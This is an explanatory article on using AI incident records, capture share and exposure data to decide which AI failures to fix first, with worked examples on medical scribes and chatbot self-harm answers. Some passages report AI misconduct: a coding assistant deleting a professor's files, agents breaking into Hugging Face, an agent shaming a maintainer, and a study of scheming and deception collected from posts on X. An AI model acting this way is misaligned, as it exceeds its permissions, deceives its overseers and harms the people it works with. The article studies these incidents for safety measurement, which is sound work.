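# Using AI incident data to decide which failures to fix first

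## What AI incident records are and how engineers use them

An AI incident record is a written account of an event in which an AI system harmed someone, nearly did so, or allegedly did so. Non-profit groups, universities and an intergovernmental body publish collections of these records, and companies keep their own. Engineers read them to learn how systems fail in use and to decide which failures to fix first. The second use is much harder because the records show only the failures that someone wrote down, and fixing those may not prevent the most harm.

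One record, Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database, involves an AI scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let the scribe transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. It added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and the claim reached her medical record. The database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page took the case from a report by the broadcaster ABC.

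An engineer at the scribe's maker could learn from this case alone that the software can put invented drug use into a patient's file, and she could write a test that replays a similar conversation. She could not tell whether the software transcribed a word incorrectly or generated the claim without any basis in the audio, which need different fixes. She also could not tell whether the error happens once in a hundred appointments or once in a million.

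A hundred such cases would let her sort them, and scattered reports already allow some sorting. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes errors that doctors reported to Avant, an Australian medical insurer, including a record of a neurological examination that never took place. The OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026) says clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in California complained of inaccurate notes from a different product, Abridge. Futurism's *Tell Me, Doc* says Ontario's auditor general reported at least one inaccuracy in procurement tests from the scribes of each of the 20 government-approved vendors. The problem therefore extends beyond one vendor. But the Ontario finding doesn't show how often each scribe erred, because a single error in the whole test would count the same as an error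 in every consultation. A hundred complaints wouldn't show the error rate either without the number of consultations.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in actual or alleged harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Green's case would have been a near miss if the urologist had deleted the sentence before anyone relied on it. A failure mode is the specific way in which a system departs from what it should do. In Green's case, the scribe added a claim to the note that nothing in the consultation supported. One failure mode can lead to many incidents, and most of its occurrences may harm nobody. A fix is any change to the model, the product or the surrounding procedure that stops the failure mode or limits the damage. For the scribe, a fix could be a program that checks each sentence of the note against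 the transcript, or a rule that the doctor must confirm every entry about drug use.

Severity is how bad the harm from one event is, on a stated scale. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a coarse scale, set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, or comparably grave damage to infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The level above is an AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Each jurisdiction decides what counts as "serious" under this scale.

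AI incident databases differ in whether they count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database does, under a working definition that covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, which would have hurt someone in different surroundings. Under the OECD's definitions, an incident requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly have led to harm is a "hazard". Perset and Aranda explicitly classify near misses as hazards. The Uber case therefore counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database but not under the OECD's definitions.

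An engineer cannot fix the mismatch by adding the OECD's hazards back in, because that category includes much more than near misses, which are malfunctions that stopped just short of harm. The hazards in the OECD's *AIM*, the public monitor built on these definitions, also include Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

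Even with a settled definition, separating incidents from near misses takes judgement. Anthropic's Claude, asked to do a routine editing task, deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who later got them back. The OECD monitor labels this an incident because the deletion itself harmed his property. Someone else could fairly call it a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that legislators also draw the line in different places. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened, while California's law SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even before anyone is hurt.

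### The public collections

Of the four collections that come up most often, engineers and researchers tend to start with the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor began work on it in late 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which he co-founded, maintains it. People submit cases, mostly from press reports, and human editors decide whether each meets the database's definition of an incident. Each entry has a number, a title hedged with "reportedly" or "allegedly", the date of the event, and one or more reports with links to their sources. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, about four per incident. Only a minority of entries had additional labels: 214 were labeled with the type of harm and 188 with the likely technical cause.

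The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to do what those editors do by hand. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into events. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and descriptive fields from three of the articles, and checks for duplicates by comparing the new event with the ten most similar ones on file. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

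The entry on Baude's lecture notes is a fair example of the result. It records the country, the date, the industry (education), those affected (consumers), the type of harm (economic or property), the system's task and degree of autonomy, and a generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident. It has no fields for the model version, the exact instruction or the file permissions, which an engineer would want when trying to prevent another deletion.

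AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a repository that indexes public reports and accepts submissions from anyone. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as an event that "becomes public" and causes or potentially causes harm. This definition excludes failures that only the developer knows about.

The AI Incident Tracker of the MIT AI Risk Repository classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. A pipeline of language models, built by the firm Arcola AI, reads the database's reports and labels each incident by who or what caused it, whether the cause was intentional, which area of risk it belongs to, and how severe each kind of harm was. These labels make the database much easier to filter and show how varied its incidents are. The pipeline labeled about half of all incidents as intentionally caused, and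 the most common purpose of the systems involved was generating deepfake videos. A team that builds medical scribes will find only a small part of the database relevant. MIT calls the patterns indicative and says they need further checking.

These collections overlap heavily because three of them are compiled from public reports and the fourth is a reanalysis of one of those three. The same failure may appear in all four only because of a single newspaper story.

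### What a developer sees

A company that runs an AI system also has what McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls "incident analogues". These are user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws in a model, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the words "harm" or "incident". The company also has logs. For an AI scribe, these could include the audio, the transcript, the draft note, the doctor's corrections and the software version, from which engineers can tell whether the mushrooms were misheard or invented. The company also knows how many consultations the product handled.

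Automated monitors add to this by screening inputs and outputs, some in real time and some from stored logs. But they miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Developers also generally can't see what happens outside their product. The log of Green's appointment would contain the false sentence but not its later effects on her, which became known because she talked to a journalist.

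The obvious remedy is to join the two kinds of record, but companies mostly do not. McGregor attributes this to liability, because an injured person's lawyers would look for a candid internal account of the harm and its causes to use in court. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. The AI Act and SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious cases to authorities.

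### How many incidents there are

The most quoted figures come from the AI Index, the annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which takes them from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% on the year before. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reported 362 for 2025, up about 55%. The same chapter shows that incidents in the OECD's monitor peaked at 435 in January 2026, the last month in the series, with a six-month average of 326. The OECD's counts are higher largely because its monitor searches the world's news automatically, while human editors compile the AI Incident Database.

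Later counts are available, but they do not extend those series. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and by September its numbering had reached 1697. Multiplying 148 by four would not give a reliable rate for 2026, because the entries include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and other old cases that editors had only now reached. The database also continues to revise its totals for past years. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined, across all years.

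Whether AI incidents are getting worse depends on the measure. The yearly count rose by half. Stanford HAI reports that, in a survey the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. These findings can all be true if people are using AI more and journalists are writing about it more.

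### The aviation model, and the steps to a fix

McGregor took the idea for his database from aviation and nuclear power, industries that systematically record their failures to prevent more of them. He credits much of aviation's safety record to analysing and archiving accidents and incidents. He says people in aviation report failures because they know the system is there to prevent a recurrence, not to punish them. AI developers had no such system and companies kept repeating one another's mistakes, so he set out to build a "collective memory".

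The analogy has limits, some of which he names. Aviation accidents involve one kind of machine doing one kind of job, whereas his AI examples range from a camera that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate to a chatbot allegedly involved in a teenager's suicide. After eight years, the shared system he hoped for, with companies and governments contributing their own data, still does not exist. AI incident records also contain few near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. An archive is also only part of what such industries have. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical fields and treats what happens after a report comes in as a separate design question.

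Most of an engineering team's work comes after the report. Suppose the scribe's maker has a file of false statements in clinical notes. The engineers first describe each failure in the same terms and estimate the capture share, the fraction of real events that reach the file. They divide the number of events by exposure, the number of consultations in which such an error could have occurred, to get a harm rate. They look for contributing causes, the technical, human or organisational factors without which the error would have been less likely or less harmful. These might include a noisy room or a doctor with no time to read the draft. For each candidate fix, they estimate the preventable share, the fraction of these events it would stop. They rank the candidates by the harm each would avert, weighing severity and cost, and build the best. Then they turn the original failures into regression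 tests, rerun them on every new version, and check whether the harm rate in real use goes down.

Public databases support the first of these steps and parts of the third. They were built mainly to share knowledge of past failures, so that a team designing a scribe can find out that scribes have invented drug use before. One well-documented case is useful for that even if it isn't typical. Atherton sorts his 148 entries into groups, including 27 on scams and impersonation and 11 on AI agents and cybersecurity, but warns that the group sizes don't measure how often each harm occurs, since they partly reflect what the editors were researching at the time. The counts alone are therefore not a good reason for a developer to fix scams first. To rank the harms, the developer would need the number of uses behind each figure, a common scale of severity, and some idea of how many cases went unreported.

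## How a failure becomes a count, and which failures are missed

Public databases hold only a fraction of AI harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel with six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure (attribution) and make a record that survives (recording). The record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure), a database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit that database's definition of an incident (scope).

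An AI scribe's errors could drop out at any of these points. These examples are invented:

- Detection: the scribe leaves a symptom out of the note. The patient never reads the note and the doctor has forgotten the remark, so nobody knows that anything is missing.
- Attribution: a pharmacist spots a wrong dose in the file, and the hospital puts it down to the doctor's typing.
- Recording: the doctor deletes an invented sentence and the software overwrites the draft. No copy of the error remains.
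- Disclosure: the vendor's support desk has forty complaints about invented drug use and shows them to nobody outside the company.
- Capture: a local newspaper in Finland runs a patient's story, but no contributor to the AI Incident Database reads it and the news service behind the OECD's monitor does not index it.
- Scope: the doctor catches the error before anyone relies on it. The OECD would class the event as a hazard, so a count of incidents leaves it out.

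Some failures pass all six easily. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a statement from the company. Their contrasting example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Lawsuits over algorithmic bias fall in between, because a record exists but proving that the algorithm was at fault takes years.

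Which failures get recorded depends on a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors told the database's staff that they submit articles they happen to come across. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most prolific submitters are or were editors of the database. What these people read therefore affects which harms look common.

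### Capture share

The capture share, the fraction of real events that reach the records, is the product of the pass rates at the six filters:

capture share = detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

Each pass rate is the fraction of events reaching a filter that get through it. With this definition, the multiplication is exact even if the filters are not independent.

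The example below compares two scribe errors, one easy to notice (invented drug use) and one easy to miss (an omitted symptom). The rates are made up. For simplicity, the last two are set to 1, meaning that every disclosed error reaches the database and fits its definition.

| | Invented drug use | Missing symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 0.5 |
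| Disclosure | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Capture share | 0.324 | 0.0045 |
| Real events | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected records | 324 | 45 |

The missing symptom is ten times as common as the other error but yields about a seventh as many records. The gap at detection is only threefold, but the gaps at all four filters multiply to a factor of 72. An engineer who ranked the two errors by their number of records would wrongly conclude that the missing symptom is the rarer one.

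If she knew the capture shares, she could divide by them to recover the true numbers. But when a share is small, a small error in it changes the result a lot. If the disclosure rate for missing symptoms were actually 0.05, the same 45 records would correspond to 20,000 events, and she could not tell this from the records.

The count can also change while the scribe stays the same. Suppose the vendor adds a button for reporting omissions, and the disclosure rate for missing symptoms rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Expected records double to 90. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is safer than trusting either count, since a constant bias cancels out. They are right if the capture share hasn't changed, but a new button, a lawsuit or a week of headlines can each change it.

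### What one record stands for

Even with a complete set of records, analysts would have to decide what to count. The AI Incident Database has reports, incidents and "variants", which are further cases in which the same system fails in the same way and causes similar harm. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, each of its 962 incidents had between 1 and 58 reports. Counting reports would give the most-covered incident 58 times the weight of an incident with one report, though the number of reports mostly reflects journalists' interest.

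Counting incidents removes that problem but leaves the harder one of deciding what counts as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as open questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from a single model that affects many people. If an update to an AI scribe inserts the same false allergy into 3,000 patient files, a database could reasonably list one incident or 3,000. An engineer looking for defects would want it counted once, while someone estimating harm would want all 3,000 counted.

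Duplicates inflate the count. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so a follow-up published a week later may become a new event. News about a death can continue for years, through a lawsuit and a verdict. Mengesha and colleagues think the window probably has a real effect on the monitor's counts.

In the researchers' own search, entries far outnumbered individual cases. They searched the OECD's monitor to find out how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. Matching entries rose nearly tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025, but most were about actual self-harm, the resulting lawsuits, or the general tendency of chatbots to answer badly on the subject. After the researchers removed duplicates and "composite narratives" (articles about a pattern instead of an event), one individual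 case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database erred in the other direction. It had 2 matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented, and its estimates for 2025 totaled between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases, three were safety tests that had drawn bad answers from chatbots, and three were composites. Two of the composites accounted for almost the entire total. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

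The count for the same harm in the same year is 77, 12, 3 or roughly 100,000, depending on the database and the unit. The paper's separate estimate from usage data is about 4 million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues consider the databases a reasonable lower limit on most harms, because under-reporting is usually so much larger than double counting. The three individual cases support a lower limit, but the figure of 110,025 is weaker evidence because it depends on how a model read two articles. An engineer can avoid some of the confusion by writing down which event to count before searching, as these researchers did. "Conversations in which the chatbot gave a bad answer" and "people who were hurt" are both legitimate units, but they give different counts and can lead to different fixes.

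### Measuring what the records miss

Estimating a capture share requires a second way of finding the same events. Yan and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for generative AI cloud services and found that people reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitors therefore caught at most 61.7% of the known incidents, and a smaller share of all incidents if people and monitors both missed some. These incidents were faults in running services, which often leave a signal such as a failed request. Monitors would probably do worse on a plausible false sentence in a clinical note, which leaves no such signal.

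Hospitals have a more direct measurement. Classen and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, compared ways of finding harm to patients in 795 records from three American hospitals. Reviewers who searched the charts for warning signs found 354 adverse events. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had found 4, roughly one for every ninety, even though medicine has an established reporting system and a duty of care. The rate for AI developers may differ, but a guess that they catch half of failures looks optimistic given this result.

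The scribe's maker could run the same kind of check. It would draw 1,000 consultations at random, have reviewers compare the audio with the note, and then look for complaints about the errors they found. If the reviewers found 40 errors and the complaints file contained 2 of them, the capture share would be about 5%. With only two matches the estimate is rough, but the engineers would learn much more from separate estimates for invented statements and for omissions than from another hundred complaints. The sample has to be random because reviewing only consultations that drew complaints would miss the errors the audit is meant to find.

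When an audit is impossible, two incomplete lists of errors can sometimes be used to estimate the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate cases of disease. Suppose 60 errors appear in complaints, 200 in doctors' corrections, and 12 in both. The complaints then contain 12 of the 200 corrected errors, or 6%. If they also contain 6% of all errors, the total is 60 ÷ 0.06 = 1,000.

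The estimate assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other error to be on the second. Usually it is more likely, because a glaring error attracts both a correction and a complaint. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially the same sources, so they are a poor pair for this estimate.

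### Bounds for unrecorded cases

Often nobody can estimate the capture share confidently, but engineers can still work out how much the missing cases could change the answer. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend partial identification, a method from the economist Charles Manski. It gives the whole range of answers that the records allow, without assuming that unrecorded cases resemble recorded ones. They propose using it to compare harm at different levels of automation, because incident databases favour highly visible events. They note that the range widens as the unreported fraction grows.

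The simplest version concerns shares. Let s be the share of recorded errors that are of one kind, and ρ the fraction of all errors that went unrecorded. In the lowest case none of the unrecorded errors are of that kind, and in the highest case all of them are. The true share therefore lies between

(1 − ρ) × s and (1 − ρ) × s + ρ

Suppose a file holds 60 invented statements and 40 omissions, so s is 0.6 for invented statements. If a tenth of all errors went unrecorded, invented statements make up between 54% and 64% of the true total, so they are certainly more common than omissions. If half went unrecorded, the range is 30% to 80%, and omissions may well be more common. Invented statements are certain to be more common only while (1 − ρ) × 0.6 is above one half, which means that fewer than one error in six went unrecorded. At the reporting rate Classen and colleagues found, their share of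 the true total could be anywhere from under 1% to over 99%.

The file alone supports only these wide bounds, but an extra assumption can narrow them. If the engineers assume that doctors are no more likely to report an omission than an invented statement, then invented statements can't be more than 60% of all errors, and with half of all errors missing from the file, the range shrinks to between 30% and 60%. The team can then debate that one assumption, which is easier than debating the whole file. A modest audit would narrow the range further.

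### Reasons not to report

Some failures go unrecorded because nobody notices them, and others because companies are reluctant to share them. McGregor blames this reluctance on legal risk, which is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. Courts are also increasingly treating software as a product that can be defective.

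The public record is consistent with such reluctance. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses in 2023, in the hope that developers would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found official responses to only 5.8% of new incidents. Developers can also stay silent for other reasons, such as not having heard about the incident or not thinking the company was at fault.

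A target can do similar damage inside a company. Suppose the scribe's maker pays managers a bonus for halving reported errors, and 6% of 1,000 errors currently reach the complaints file. The managers could repair the software until it makes only 500 errors, which is hard, or make the complaint form longer so that only 3% get through. Either change cuts the count from 60 to 30. One sign of suppressed reporting is that reports of minor errors and near misses fall while serious cases, which are difficult to hide, continue as before. Because the count also depends on how many errors get reported, a rising count may be good news in the first months of a new reporting system.

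Incentives to report can also inflate a count. Sidhu and colleagues mention that the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard of submitters to widen its coverage. This is sensible for an archive, but if the leaderboard works, the count rises even when AI has not become more dangerous.

### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting could in principle remove the choice, but the existing laws cover few events.

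The EU's AI Act has separate incident-reporting duties for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to national authorities. Companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports.

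California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of the most advanced "frontier" models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
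- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

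OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and state officials found that the event did not meet California's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The wording of the law suggests why. Two of its categories require death or injury, and an intrusion into another company's computers that injures nobody fits neither. It is also well short of a catastrophe. The deception category requires that the developer be deceived, which breaking into a third party's systems does not do in itself, and that catastrophic risk materially increase.

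OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI says the public has learned of recent cases like this one only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. This would directly address the fear of lawsuits, which a lower reporting threshold alone would not do.

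Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, doubt that rules for frontier developers can reach far enough, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where its developer cannot see what it does. They also say the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They want reporting duties along the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, and infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. In the capture-share formula, the wider duties would improve detection and the infrastructure would improve disclosure.

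A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the competing terms and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects its thresholds to be politically difficult and advises governments to start with security incidents, where they already have working systems for sharing data and companies have less to fear from the courts.

### A count taken from posts on X

The Loss of Control Observatory takes its cases from X rather than from companies or newspapers. It searches for posts in which users share screenshots or transcripts of AI systems disobeying or deceiving them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

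The Observatory's staff describe the method in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word for deception or a strong reaction such as shock, and had an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each of these out of 9 for evidence of "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer did not intend) or related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which gave 698 incidents.

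The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That's decent support for the scores, but the sample is small and the test can't show whether a screenshot is authentic. Most of the incidents scored near the cutoff, including 516 that scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour. Only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib after he rejected its code.

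The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The researchers considered whether people had simply started talking about the subject more. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose by 1.3. If 1.7 is a fair measure of the growth in attention, a factor of about 2.9 remains unexplained.

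This comparison makes it unlikely that general chatter explains the whole rise, but it doesn't show that the models behaved worse. Many more people may have been using coding agents, which can delete files and leave logs that are easy to screenshot. Users may also have learned what a convincing post looks like, which would raise the share of posts scoring 5 even if the agents behaved the same. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers, and that the Observatory thinks its figures are too low, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises its significance and posts about it. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) relays the Observatory's caution that the spread of AI tools and users' willingness to post both affect the statistics.

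Newer figures are harder to interpret. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. July's count was nearly double June's, as headlines reported, but its rate of 9.9 a day is about the same as the 10.0 a day the paper found for the 32 days to 12 March. Either the rate fell in the spring and recovered, or the Observatory changed what it counts, in which case the two series are not comparable. News of the Hugging Face breach in July may also have made users more willing to post about their own agents.

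Atherton reported that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries in May, June and July combined. That is fewer than half the number of cases the Observatory found in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues take gaps like this as evidence that news-based databases under-represent scheming. They are probably right, since few newspapers would cover an agent that ignored a developer's instruction. But the two totals measure different things, because many of the Observatory's cases would be too minor for the database's editors to include. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the Observatory's more than 300 July cases as a single AI incident.

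An engineer who builds coding agents will find the individual posts more useful than the total. A screenshot of an agent faking an approval shows her a failure mode she can try to reproduce, however many people it happened to. To learn whether her own agent is getting worse, she would need to detect such behaviour in its logs the same way each time and know the number of sessions in which it could have occurred.

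## Dividing counts by use

The number of records of a failure is the product of three quantities:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × capture share

Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could occur, and the harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of that use. The formula is true by definition, but it is useful because a count alone doesn't show which of the three has changed.

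Suppose an AI scribe improves while its maker wins new customers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Harmful errors per 1,000 consultations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful errors | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Capture share | 5% | 5% |
| Records | 50 | 100 |

The number of records doubles even though each patient's risk has halved. It would also double if use stayed flat and the software became twice as dangerous, or if a press campaign doubled the share of incidents that get recorded and nothing else changed.

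Growth factors between two periods multiply in the same way. Here the count grew by a factor of 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2. To find the change in the harm rate, an analyst must divide the growth in the count by the growth in exposure and by the growth in the capture share. Most published comparisons divide only by the growth in exposure.

The denominator also has to include only the uses in which the failure could occur. A scribe can omit an allergy only if the patient mentions one. If 500 notes omit an allergy in a million consultations, and patients mention one in 100,000 of them, the rate is 0.05% per consultation but 0.5% per opportunity. If the vendor then sold the scribe to allergy clinics, more patients would mention allergies, so the rate per consultation would rise even though the software and the rate per opportunity stayed the same.

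### Ranking products by incidents

Researchers at the news site Cybernews counted the AI tools named in 346 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025. According to Voice&Data (2026), ChatGPT appeared in 35 of them, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each.

ChatGPT therefore has 3.2 times as many incidents as each rival. If the capture shares are equal, ChatGPT has a higher harm rate than a rival only when people use it less than 3.2 times as much as the rival. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures that put ChatGPT at roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms in 2024 and 2025. If ChatGPT had 60% of the traffic and a rival had 6%, ChatGPT would have about a third as many incidents per visit as the rival. If the rival had 30%, ChatGPT would have about 1.6 times as many.

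Even traffic is a poor denominator for this list. The 35 cases include copyright disputes in German courts as well as harm to users' mental health, and the number of conversations is a sensible measure of exposure only for the mental health cases. Journalists may also be more likely to name ChatGPT than a tool their readers don't know. The ranking leaves out most of the 346 records because they name no tool.

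### The monitoring question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for separating harm from use with public data. It starts with a four-part "monitoring question", abbreviated SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The scribe's maker might ask, "Of the notes the scribe drafts (subject) from consultations in which the patient mentions a medicine (opportunity), how many give the wrong dose (risk event) per month (timeframe)?" The subject and opportunity together define the exposure. Writing them down first stops an analyst from counting errors in one set of consultations and dividing by the number in another.

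The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two consecutive periods. The researchers sort the evidence into four tiers:

- Tier 1: an authoritative source, such as official crash filings, gives the number directly.
- Tier 2: the analyst combines partial sources, or proxies, into an estimate.
- Tier 3: experts supply a plausible range.
- Tier 4: the analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

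The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. If harm has grown faster than exposure, the harm rate is rising. Combining the direction of the harm rate with the direction of exposure gives four "trajectories", each with a suggested response:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| Exposure falling | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

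When the data are not enough to determine one of the directions, the question is "unclassifiable". Wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition are an example. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in 2024. Seven US federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody keeps a full count of those. The true number of wrongful arrests could be almost anywhere between the two documented cases and the unknown total number of searches.

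Deliberate attacks are also hard to classify because their exposure, the number of attempts, can't be counted reliably. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and firms rarely report the ones that fail. Recorded data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two twelve-month periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Without a reliable count of attempts, neither change can be expressed as a rate. The researchers count "unclassifiable" as a finding because it shows which data are missing. An engineering team that gets this result should probably fund better measurement before it funds a fix.

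### The self-harm estimate

The researchers' main example is a question about chatbots' bad answers to American users who seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which they also used the incident databases to study. They found no Tier 1 source for 2024 or 2025, so they used proxies to answer it.

They first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot in a given week, using OpenAI's published user totals, the share of ChatGPT users who are American (about 18%), and ChatGPT's share of web traffic. The estimate rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

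They then estimated the number of relevant conversations from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this percentage to every chatbot's users in each week gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate how often the answers were bad, they used OpenAI's tests of its own models on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. They inferred that the default ChatGPT model gave undesired responses 60% of the time through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated the model. Multiplying each month's rate by that month's number of conversations gave about 2.4 million conversations with undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

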